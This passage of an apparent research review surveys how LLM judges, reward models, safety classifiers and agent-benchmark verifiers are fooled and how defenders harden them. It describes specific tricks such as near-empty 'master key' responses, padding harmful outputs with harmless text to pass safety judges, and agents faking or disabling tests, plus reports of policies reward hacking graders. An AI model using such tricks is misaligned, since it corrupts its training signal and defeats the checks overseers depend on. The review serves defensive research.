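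Even without adaptation, an attack that combines several tricks succeeded every time against re-tokenization, and the empty answer succeeded 90% of the time. The average may also overstate how well re-tokenization works. RobustJudge counts an attack as successful if the grade rises by more than the measured quality of the response. According to the published averages, grades rose by about 0.7 points out of 10 with re-tokenization and fell by at least 2 points with each of the other three defenses. The advantage of re-tokenization therefore seems to come from the correction for quality, not from lower grades for manipulated responses.

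The detector caught 65% of the attacked responses, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about a third of the honest ones. It caught every response that ended in optimized gibberish, but only 13% of those from an attack that uses a language model to rewrite the text. Perplexity filters did worse, with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an earlier perplexity detector that did reasonably well against short phrases appended to a response. Its designers conceded that an attacker could optimize for a high grade and low perplexity together.

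Li, Xu and colleagues had some success with a defense fitted to a single attack. They tuned the judge's prompt to resist fake claims that the grading was finished, using only Chinese-to-English translations, and then tested it on five other language pairs and two more attacks. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average success rate over the three attacks was 17.5%, compared with 62% for a widely used prompt. With Openchat-3.5, the tuned prompt did worse than the widely used one, at 6% compared with 2%. The protection carried over to other attacks for only some judges, and the study did not optimize any attack against the new prompt.

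Initial tests can make a judge look more robust than it is. Alibaba's commercial judge, PAI-Judge, scored the standard attacks at about 2 out of 10. Li, Xu and colleagues then combined two of these failed attacks, an optimized response and a long stretch of irrelevant text, and received an 8. They did not need access to the judge's weights, and they reported the flaw to Alibaba.

Other studies have optimized attacks against judges. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an evolutionary search reached success rates of up to 73.8% and was the strongest attack on four of five judges. On the fifth, a simple planted instruction succeeded slightly more often (60.1% versus 58.2%), so attacks on a weak judge do not always need optimization. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes an attack that adapts a response's style to a particular judge. A common defense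 estimates how much of the judge's score comes from features such as length and headers, then subtracts that part. This defense was largely ineffective because the attack exploited subtler preferences than the features it corrects for.

### Safety judges under changed conditions

Some judges fail without any optimization against them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges, which decide whether a model's output is harmful. A language model rewrote each of 100 outputs, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. A person who labeled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. When the outputs read like stories, the judge from HarmBench (a collection of harmful requests) had a false-negative rate, the share of harmful outputs passed as safe, of 0.36, up from 0.12. This increase, equal to 12 outputs,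 was the largest. The bulleted lists made almost no difference.

Next, Eiras and colleagues added harmless text around the harmful content. WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of the four at 93%, then classified every harmful output as safe. Adding the harmless text only at the end had the same effect. The HarmBench judge missed fewer harmful outputs when the amount of added text was moderate, but its false-negative rate reached 0.94 when the text was long enough. Nobody had tuned these additions to a particular judge, so they were new manipulations but not adaptive attacks. High accuracy on ordinary data did not predict which judges would withstand the added text.

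*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with people on a much larger scale. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, using five methods that ranged from simply asking to optimized attacks. People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. Four judges then classified outputs from this set.

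On a balanced sample of 2,746 outputs, many of the judges performed close to chance. When the researchers asked for the harmful content directly, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different cut-off would not have helped much. Accuracy also varied with the subject of the request. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. One judge was right on only 17% of the outputs that the three others had all misclassified.

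These figures come from a selected sample and do not mean that safety judges in general perform no better than chance. People rated only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, and just 1,437 of the 6,642 were actually harmful. This selection removed the obvious refusals, which judges presumably classify well, and left the confusing cases.

But optimization performs a similar selection. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the output that a judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison, it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors. With so many attempts, it found the judge's mistakes more often than it found harmful answers, even though nobody had designed it to fool the judge. A policy that produces many responses and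 learns from the highest-scoring ones could likewise end up with responses that a grader has mistakenly scored highly.

### How defenders can reply

A company that runs a leaderboard can limit submissions and hide the detailed scores, so real attackers may not get hundreds of attempts. The limit would have to be strict, since the successful searches against the defended versions of Gemini needed a median of only 14 to 46 queries. An attacker could also practice on a different model, but Jain and colleagues found that this works poorly. When they replayed 62 successful attack sequences, the sequences worked again 67% of the time against the same defender but only 12% of the time against a different one. Sequences that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in just 6 of 114 trials. Strict limits and a private judge therefore probably give good protection against outside attackers, but they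 give none against a policy in training, because the grader must score its responses throughout. With eight responses per prompt, the policy has made 800 graded attempts after only 100 prompts.

A defense can also be useful if it only makes attacks harder, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers. In their competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense, and 0.4% with MELON. A drop that large could be enough to discourage a student or a small company. It might also help against a policy in training, because the policy is rewarded for a manipulation only as often as the grader accepts it, and a manipulation that is rarely rewarded may disappear before training reinforces it. The benefit was much smaller for other models, and with GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the success rate was slightly higher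 with MELON than without it.

The strongest objection is that these defenses protect against users and injected text, not against a policy in training. The policy's task is easier in one respect, because manipulating a grader requires only a better grade, while an attack on an agent must cause a particular harmful action. But the attackers in these studies had advantages that a policy lacks. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement learning attacker a description of each defense and rewarded it only for breaking it. A policy starts with ordinary attempts at its task and can earn reward by doing the task well.

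The way that attacker learned is nevertheless worrying. At first, Data Sentinel stopped all its attempts. Midway through training, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A policy that stumbled on a partial success could refine it in the same way.

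## Training graders on examples of manipulation

A patient attacker can break most defenses built against known attacks, but many graders will only face weaker opponents. For these graders, it matters how far training on some manipulations protects against others. The most encouraging result began with a failed training run. Zhao and colleagues were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The small model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and it stopped solving anything. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct, even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

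### Master keys

Zhao and colleagues call such strings master keys, because a single string gets a "correct" verdict on many different questions. They tested ten, using each as the entire response to every question in five test sets, two general and three mathematical. Four of the strings were a space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that might open a solution, namely "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the strings contains an answer, so every "correct" verdict is a false positive.

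| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst rate for one string on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones need their own tests. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on one of the general test sets, but accepted it on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Testing Claude only on the general questions would have missed this weakness.

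Qwen2.5-72B accepted the keys about five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B, so larger judges were not safer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. As evidence, they report that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt made false positives much rarer, especially for large judges.

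### Twenty thousand opening sentences

To build a better judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had published. They sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labeled it NO. These sentences are relevant and sensible but contain no answer. A typical one begins "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode" and then restates the question.

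The researchers checked that none of the ten master keys appeared among the training examples. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on all 180,000 examples and named the results Master-RM. The 7B version rejected all ten keys every time on four of the five test sets, and on the fifth it accepted them 0.7% of the time on average. The added examples were all sentences, yet the judge also rejected lone punctuation marks and blank spaces.

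The extra training examples did not make the new judge, Master-RM-7B, too strict. On 500 ordinary responses, its agreement with human graders was 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for a model trained without those examples. On a harder public test of verifiers, Master-RM-7B was right 84.4% of the time and the other model 82.5%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a small share of targeted examples can protect a judge against attacks it has not seen. The 7B results support this conclusion for these ten strings.

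### What the extra examples added

The model trained without the extra examples is called Multi-sub RM. It started from the same 7B model and learned from the same 160,000 responses, so it shows how much the other 20,000 contributed. On four of the test sets, they had almost nothing left to fix, because Multi-sub RM accepted no key more than 0.5% of the time. The two models differ noticeably only on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many fields:

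| Response | 7B without extra examples | Master-RM-7B | Master-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 11.5% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| "." | 1.2% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| "," | 1.9% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| ":" | 11.0% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Solution" | 6.0% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| "Solution" in Chinese | 0.0% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
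| "Solution" in Japanese | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| "Solution" in Spanish | 0.2% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Average | 5.2% | 0.7% | 3.6% |

The extra examples cut the average on this test set from 5.2% to 0.7%, which is a real improvement. But most of the protection came from the ordinary examples. Averaged over all five test sets, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted the keys 12.6% of the time, Multi-sub RM 1.1% and Master-RM-7B 0.1%. (The untrained model also had a slightly different prompt, so training may not explain the whole of the first drop.)

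Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts master keys two-thirds of the time, labeled the 160,000 ordinary responses. A small model trained on those labels still learned to reject nearly all master keys. Presumably the large judge was mostly right about the real attempts in that dataset, and the small model learned from them to look for a matching answer. If so, a judge can become resistant to a trick without seeing any examples of it, just by learning to grade ordinary responses more accurately.

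The 32B version is harder to assess because there is no 32B model without the extra examples to compare it with. It accepted up to 5.4% of the near-empty responses, and did worse on five of the ten keys than the smaller model that had no extra examples. Both versions of Master-RM always rejected "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which is the only complete sentence among the keys and therefore the most similar to the added examples. The 32B version did worst on a single Spanish word and on punctuation. This fits the idea that protection weakens as responses become less like the training examples, although ten strings are too few to establish it.

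A false-positive rate of 5% is probably harmless on easy questions. A policy that can solve 40% of the questions honestly would lose reward by switching to a string that works 5% of the time. But on questions the policy can't solve at all, the string would be its only source of reward.

All ten keys also lack an answer, so a judge that has learned to say NO whenever the answer is missing will reject them. The 20,000 opening sentences teach that rule. The test therefore shows that the rule carries over from long responses without an answer to very short ones, but not what the judge would do with a response that gives a wrong answer and adds something to make it look right.

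Zhao and colleagues also searched for new keys automatically. They collected about 1.5 million short entries from Wikipedia, worked solutions and a database of English words, and ranked them by how close they were in meaning to each of three known keys. For each key, they tested two of the five closest entries, chosen at random, on GPT-4o, which accepted all six at least occasionally. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it accepted "Let's do this step by step." 50.0% of the time and "mental process" 16.1%. Small differences in wording had large effects. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" on 40.1% of these problems but "The solution" on only 7.6%.

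The search found similar strings so easily that listing the bad ones could not protect a judge. The published results cover only GPT-4o, not Master-RM. Master-RM would probably reject most of the new strings because, like the known ones, they contain no answers.

### Thirteen patterns against verifiers

Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of manipulations. For 471 math problems, they wrote wrong answers in 13 patterns, including empty symbols, gibberish, web formatting, planted instructions and openings that announce the answer is correct. Two of the patterns came from the policy that had exploited their own verifier, and the researchers devised the other 11.

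That verifier is a warning about ordinary training. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned a 1.5B model on about 20,000 examples of correct grading, none of them chosen to teach it about manipulation. Among the difficult answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected, the share of correct ones it recognized rose from 49% to 62%. But it also became easier to fool with five of the six patterns for which the main results give figures:

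| Pattern | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Openings that claim correctness | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Explanations of the answer | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Web formatting | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Planted instructions | 5.3% | 16.1% |

Training on ordinary graded answers therefore seems to have made one verifier much more robust and another less robust. Several differences between them could matter. Zhao and colleagues' model was larger, was trained on eight times as many examples and gave its verdict immediately. Huang and colleagues' verifier wrote out its reasoning first, which gave a misleading response more opportunity to influence the verdict.

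xVerify, a verifier that also gives its verdict immediately, did far better. Its 0.5B and 3B versions accepted at most 1.1% of the wrong answers in any of the six patterns. Huang and colleagues then trained a policy with the 3B version as part of the verifier. The reward stayed within 0.004 of an independent check by GPT-4o, and they saw no reward hacking. They credit this to xVerify's training on a simple choice between correct and incorrect and to its lack of intermediate reasoning, not to any exposure to manipulations. An immediate verdict is not enough, since Qwen2.5-72B also answered only YES or NO in the tests of master keys and was one of the worst judges.

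Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 1.2% of the manipulated answers written by Huang and colleagues, and 0.4% of those that were empty symbols. Zhao and colleagues found that the same model accepted a lone colon on 90.8% of the GSM8K problems. The prompts probably explain much of this gap. Huang's team usually gave untrained verifiers only the reference and the response, without the question, and told them to reject nonsensical answers. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge, so showing that training made a judge robust requires a comparison under the same prompt.

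Neither study tested Master-RM on the 13 patterns. They would be a much harder test than the master keys, because some of them can accompany a definite but wrong answer.

### Training against one family and testing on others

Tamber and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether protection carries over between families. They trained several versions of a 3B reward model, most of them against a single kind of manipulation, and tested each version on four kinds of attack. They compared five training methods:

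- Simple edits insert, delete or swap letters, or repeat, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's own gradient to choose replacement tokens that should raise the score.
- Embedding shifts slightly change the numbers that represent each token inside the model, in the direction that most increases its training loss. This is a one-step version of the min-max training used on images.
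- Inserted sentences add an unrelated sentence to a response.
- Paraphrases reword the response, and the model learns to give both versions similar scores.

For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, the training compares each response x with a manipulated version x′. If s is the score, it adds a squared hinge penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = usual loss + w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))².

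If the manipulation raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the score stays the same or falls, the penalty is zero. The weight w sets how much manipulation counts in training relative to ordinary accuracy. The penalty requires no human labels because it is based only on the assumption that random damage or an irrelevant sentence should never raise a response's score.

Three of the attacks were searches that edit a worse response until it outscores a better one. Two of these searches used simple edits and gradient-guided swaps, as in training. The third used language-model-guided swaps, in which a separate model proposes words that fit the context. No version of the reward model had trained on these. The fourth attack, an inserted sentence, only had to raise the score of a good response. The table gives the attack success rate and, in parentheses, the average number of edits (512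 for a failed search):

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model-guided swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding shifts | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
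| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Some protection carried over. Training on gradient-guided swaps lowered the success rate of simple edits by 20 points, to 73.7%. With the highest weight that Tamber and colleagues tried, that rate fell to 30.3%, below the 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps. Both kinds of edit usually leave garbled text, so a model that learns to penalize garbled text will resist both. Training on inserted sentences also helped a little against edits, although insertions and edits have less in common.

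Training gave very little protection against language-model-guided swaps, which succeeded at least 96% of the time against every model in the table. Combining four training methods gave the broadest protection, but these swaps still succeeded 97% of the time. The strongest training on gradient-guided swaps reduced their success rate only to 89.7%. The two attacks have similar names and both replace tokens, but language-model-guided swaps leave much more readable text.

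This figure may overstate how often the reward model was fooled, because Tamber and colleagues did not check the quality of the edited responses, and enough plausible word changes can alter what a response says. One of their examples started as instructions for building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 word swaps, it outscored a refusal, but its final step now warned that sharing racist content was dangerous and illegal. The response still contained the earlier instructions, so it should not have won, but some of the edits may have justified a higher score.

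Each training edit was a single step, while the attacks could take hundreds. Single-step training had already failed against multi-step attacks on images, so stronger examples might have protected the reward models better, though they would have required more computing.

The same methods worked less evenly on rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Training on inserted sentences cut the success rate of that attack from 21.1% to 0.2%, but gradient-guided swaps then succeeded 100% of the time, up from 97.9%, and needed fewer edits. Light training on simple edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 28.9%. Most of these changes are small, but they show that training against one family of attacks does not always protect against another and can make it more effective.

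### Reading the high success rates

Tamber and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that the training barely worked, because they gave the attacker a large budget so that they could compare how many edits each model withstood. The combined training roughly tripled that number for simple edits and gradient-guided swaps. For language-model-guided swaps, it rose from 49 to 83, so those attacks became slower, though they still nearly always succeeded.

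A low search limit can mislead in the opposite direction. The researchers used simple edits to attack a retriever, a model that finds relevant documents, before and after it had trained on such edits. A search of up to about 8,000 candidates succeeded 72% of the time before training and 9% after. When the limit was 16 times higher, the rates were 99.7% and 78%. The smaller search alone would have suggested that training cut the success rate by almost nine-tenths.

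Neither search closely resembles a policy in training, which spreads its attempts over many prompts and does not normally edit one bad response repeatedly.

Tamber and colleagues therefore also trained policies against their reward models, which exposed the models to whatever the policies produced. Policies trained against the reward models with the combined training drifted less from their starting point, which suggests less reward hacking. A separate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the resulting 8B policies on 1,774 prompts. At one setting, it preferred the policy trained with the combined reward model 46.1% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 39.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and treating it as a real improvement assumes that the policies had not learned anything that also fools Gemini.

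More ordinary data may improve robustness as much as examples of manipulation do, as it did for the judge trained without opening sentences. Tamber and colleagues attacked a public 3B reward model whose makers had trained it on 26 million preference pairs, apparently with no adversarial training. Language-model-guided swaps succeeded against it 89.7% of the time and needed 180 edits on average, compared with 97% and 83 edits against the model with combined training. The two models were about equally robust to the other two searches, but inserted sentences fooled the public model more often, at 0.56%. However, the 8B model from the same series was easier to fool than the 3B model in every test, so more data or a larger model does not guarantee robustness.

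### An attacker trained to find the examples

Developers can also train another model to find manipulations. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* does this with a method called Adv-RM, which rewards the attacking model most when the target reward model scores its response above average and a second reward model scores it very low. When the two disagree this strongly, the target has probably scored a bad response too highly.

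The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models of the time. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human reviewers confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks. The attacks on one model had little or no effect on the others. A published collection of such examples might therefore be of little use to a developer whose reward model has different weaknesses.

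To harden a reward model, the researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary response and marked the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, retrained the model from scratch, and ran the attacker again. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the hardened model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The procedure took about three times as much compute as ordinary training.

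*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports the hardened models' resistance only to Adv-RM's own attacker. It compares that attacker with synonym replacement and style changes on ordinary reward models, but reports no such comparison for the hardened ones. Policy training went better with the hardened models, which is indirect evidence of wider protection because the policies were free to find other tricks. But a simpler method, which compares responses with random ones written for other prompts, also did well in the same experiments, so some of the benefit may come from clearly bad examples of any kind, not just those an attacker finds. Adv-RM can also miss responses that fool both reward models, because its attacker is not rewarded for producing them.

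*reWordBench* (2025) covers milder changes, such as paraphrases, that should not affect which of two responses is better. The highest-ranked reward models on a standard benchmark were all brittle under these changes. The paper proposes training the reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. This made the scores more consistent, and a policy aligned using the model produced better outputs, according to automatic judges. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the *reWordBench* changes to compare several training methods, and notes that some of the changes specifically target code, mathematics and safety prompts.

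As Tamber and colleagues point out, *reWordBench* did not test whether this consistency helps against deliberate attacks. Their own experiment suggests that it helps little, since training on paraphrases lowered the success rate of every search in the table above by less than two points. A model trained to score honest paraphrases consistently can still be fooled by edits chosen to raise its score.

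### How near is near enough

Training on examples of manipulation seems to protect a grader against a new manipulation when the new one shares the feature the grader learned to detect. Whether the two look alike or belong to the same research category predicts this poorly. For example, a judge that learned to reject an opening sentence with no answer also rejects a lone colon, because both lack an answer, even though they look nothing alike. Gradient-guided and language-model-guided swaps are nearly the same operation, but only the first reliably leaves garbled text, so a model that has learned to treat garbled text as a sign of manipulation is little better at detecting the second.

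If this is right, developers should choose training examples for the rule they teach as well as for their variety. Twenty thousand opening sentences are not at all varied, but they teach that a response needs an answer, and that rule applies to a huge number of strings. Adding more near-empty responses would do little to help a judge that faces wrong answers accompanied by confident claims. That judge would need examples in which the claim is persuasive and the answer doesn't match the reference.

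A verifier can check a response against the reference answer, whatever distracting text the response contains. A reward model usually has no reference. Edited text can be fluent and relevant but still worse than the alternative, without lacking any single feature that the model could check for. This difference is probably the main reason training on examples nearly eliminated master keys but left reward models vulnerable to readable edits.

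## Finding and repairing manipulations in rounds

A grader may not need to withstand novel manipulations if its developers can find and repair each one soon enough. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes one such case. Its developers were training an agent against a verifier that partly relied on a judge. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and earned undeserved passes. The developers ended the reward hacking by adding a general style check.

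In the strongest version of this argument, the defenders search for manipulations before training exposes them, using more information than any policy will have. They repair the grader and search again until they find nothing new. Each repair only has to stop the latest manipulation and its close variants. A determined attacker might still find another, but a policy can only exploit the manipulations it happens to produce, and the search may already have found most of those.

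### Repairing a rubric before training

A rubric is a list of criteria for a task. A judge checks a response against each criterion, and the reward is the share that the response satisfies. If a rubric on the capital of France asks only whether the response names Paris, a response that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to close such gaps before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, treats each task separately:

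1. A language model writes a first rubric from the task alone.
2. An attacker model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but contains a defect, and names the defect.
3. The judge grades the response. If it gets full marks, another model checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The judge must now give the response less than full marks, and a reviewer model must agree that the new criteria catch the defect and keep the valid old ones.
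5. The revised rubric becomes the next target. A record of past attacks and repairs guides the later rounds.

The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 mini was the judge and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played all the other roles.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics preferred the better of two responses. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy rose from 70.1% with the original rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones, while the best competing method reached 74.0%. Concrete attacks mattered, because accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain came from better criteria rather than additional ones. Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies with the rubrics, and RubricArmor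 came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods.

Yang and colleagues did not test the final rubrics against an attacker from outside the loop. When a rubric stops changing, that shows only that one attacker no longer finds defects in it. The same model also judged which defects were real, so any it failed to recognize would have gone unrepaired. The trained policies are the closest thing to an outside test, because they could have exploited any remaining gap. They still did well when the scoring corrected for length and formatting, and on health questions graded by doctors' criteria. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which seems right.

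### Fuzzing a verifier

When a verifier is ordinary software, defenders can test it by fuzzing, a standard method that feeds a program many generated inputs to expose its bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed three small verifiers, which checked arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls and short programs. Ray had planted common bugs in all three, such as accepting the first number anywhere in a response. The buggy verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong responses respectively, and stricter versions accepted none.

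Ray added the fixes one at a time. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the arithmetic verifier's false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining false positives. The JSON verifier needed five fixes. Ray also ran a simple search that picked responses from a fixed pool, using only the reward as feedback. Against the buggy arithmetic verifier, it found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 runs.

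Ray wrote the bugs, the test cases and the stricter verifiers, so the zeros show only that known fixes stop known bugs. The held-out cases were reworded versions of the same errors, and no language model was trained against the verifiers. This kind of fuzzing can miss any manipulation that its templates don't cover.

Ray's test of existing software is more informative. The open-source verifier math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, and some developers would count that as correct. Fuzzing can find where two verifiers disagree, but someone still has to decide which is right. A low false-positive rate can also be misleading, since the validator jsonschema rejected all 80 bad tool calls only because it could not read any of them.

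### Hackers and fixers

Language models can look for manipulations that nobody has put in a template. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which a hacker model tries to pass a coding task's verifier without doing the task, a fixer model patches the verifier, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which a policy normally can't.

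Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repairs with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, whose tasks ask for fast code for graphics processors, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 0%. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry out exploits that other teams had published, some discovered by people, and their success rate fell from 62% to 0%. The repairs thus stopped manipulations that came from outside the loop. Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, where the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for the model's own attacks and from 50% to 39% for published ones. KernelBench tasks share one verifier, so a repair for one task protects them all.

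The KernelBench test was static, however, because Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and replayed them against each version of the verifier. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, ran a harder test four months later, in which some attackers could read the repaired verifier. They first moved the grading into a separate sandbox that the agent couldn't alter, and then ran up to 15 rounds with GPT-5.6 Luna as hacker and fixer. The table shows how the stronger Claude Opus 5 did on 102 Terminal Bench tasks:

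| Stage | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without the verifier's code | Attacks that succeed with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

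Repairing in rounds worked better than repairing once. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks and made a single repair, with the same checks on honest work, attackers with the code succeeded 83.3% of the time. On one task, the hacker answered each repair with a new way of disabling or faking the tests, and the later repairs removed a weakness that the single repair had left in place. Letting the hacker read the code also helped. When it couldn't, the final success rate for attackers with the code was 91.2%.

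But 15 rounds did not produce a sound verifier. On KernelBench, the repaired verifiers stopped every attack by Opus 5 when it couldn't see their code, but only 19% of its attacks when it could. The 0% attack success rate therefore depended on hiding the code from the attacker. A policy in training falls between these two cases because it doesn't see the code but can learn from thousands of graded attempts. Zeng and colleagues leave training a policy against the repaired verifiers to future work.

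### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

No search before release will find every manipulation, so it also matters how quickly a defense can learn from one found after release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied this for jailbreaks. Its results are dated, because the defended models were GPT-4o and two small open models of that time.

The researchers took six jailbreak strategies and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a filter on these together with harmless requests. This cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies, and by 93.6% for altered versions of them. The filter refused barely more harmless requests than before. Much of the improvement came from the imitations, since the average success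 rate was about 12% without them and 1.3% with them.

The altered versions were still closely related to the originals. For example, the filter learned from requests written in a Caesar cipher or in numeric codes and was then tested on requests in Morse code. Peng and colleagues never left out a whole strategy, so their results show only that a few examples can protect against the rest of a family. Their proposal doesn't require protection against other families, because the defender would respond to each new family when it appeared. They do warn that attackers who knew the method might design attacks to evade it.

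Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags unfamiliar prompts and keeps learning from them. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new wave of attacks, though one wave took 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that monitors a deployed filter's traffic for new jailbreaks and for harmful subjects the filter misses, then retrains the filter. Some blind spots might survive the update because the current filter helps select the retraining data.

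### Nine rounds of Go

The best evidence against relying on rounds comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any person, but earlier researchers trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker plays badly by normal standards and wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones that it then fails to protect. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could remove this weakness.

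KataGo's own developers had already added such positions to its training. The old attacker won no games against one of the retrained versions, but after further training it won 92% of them. Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of their own. In each round, the defender trained until it reliably beat the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. The table gives the win rates of new attackers. "Visits" measures how much the defender searches before each move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

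| Defender | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick that makes KataGo give away stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
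| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The 4% in the last row shows that the rounds gave some protection. But almost all the successful attacks were still ring attacks, which amateurs can easily learn to stop. After nine rounds of training on this single family of attacks, the program had not learned what the attacks had in common.

Each repair worked against the attack it targeted, and the defenders also kept beating attackers from earlier rounds. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The Go results show that a defender can't stop after some number of rounds and assume it is robust. They are weaker evidence against continuing the repairs, since a tenth round could have trained the defender against the attacker that won 81% of its games.

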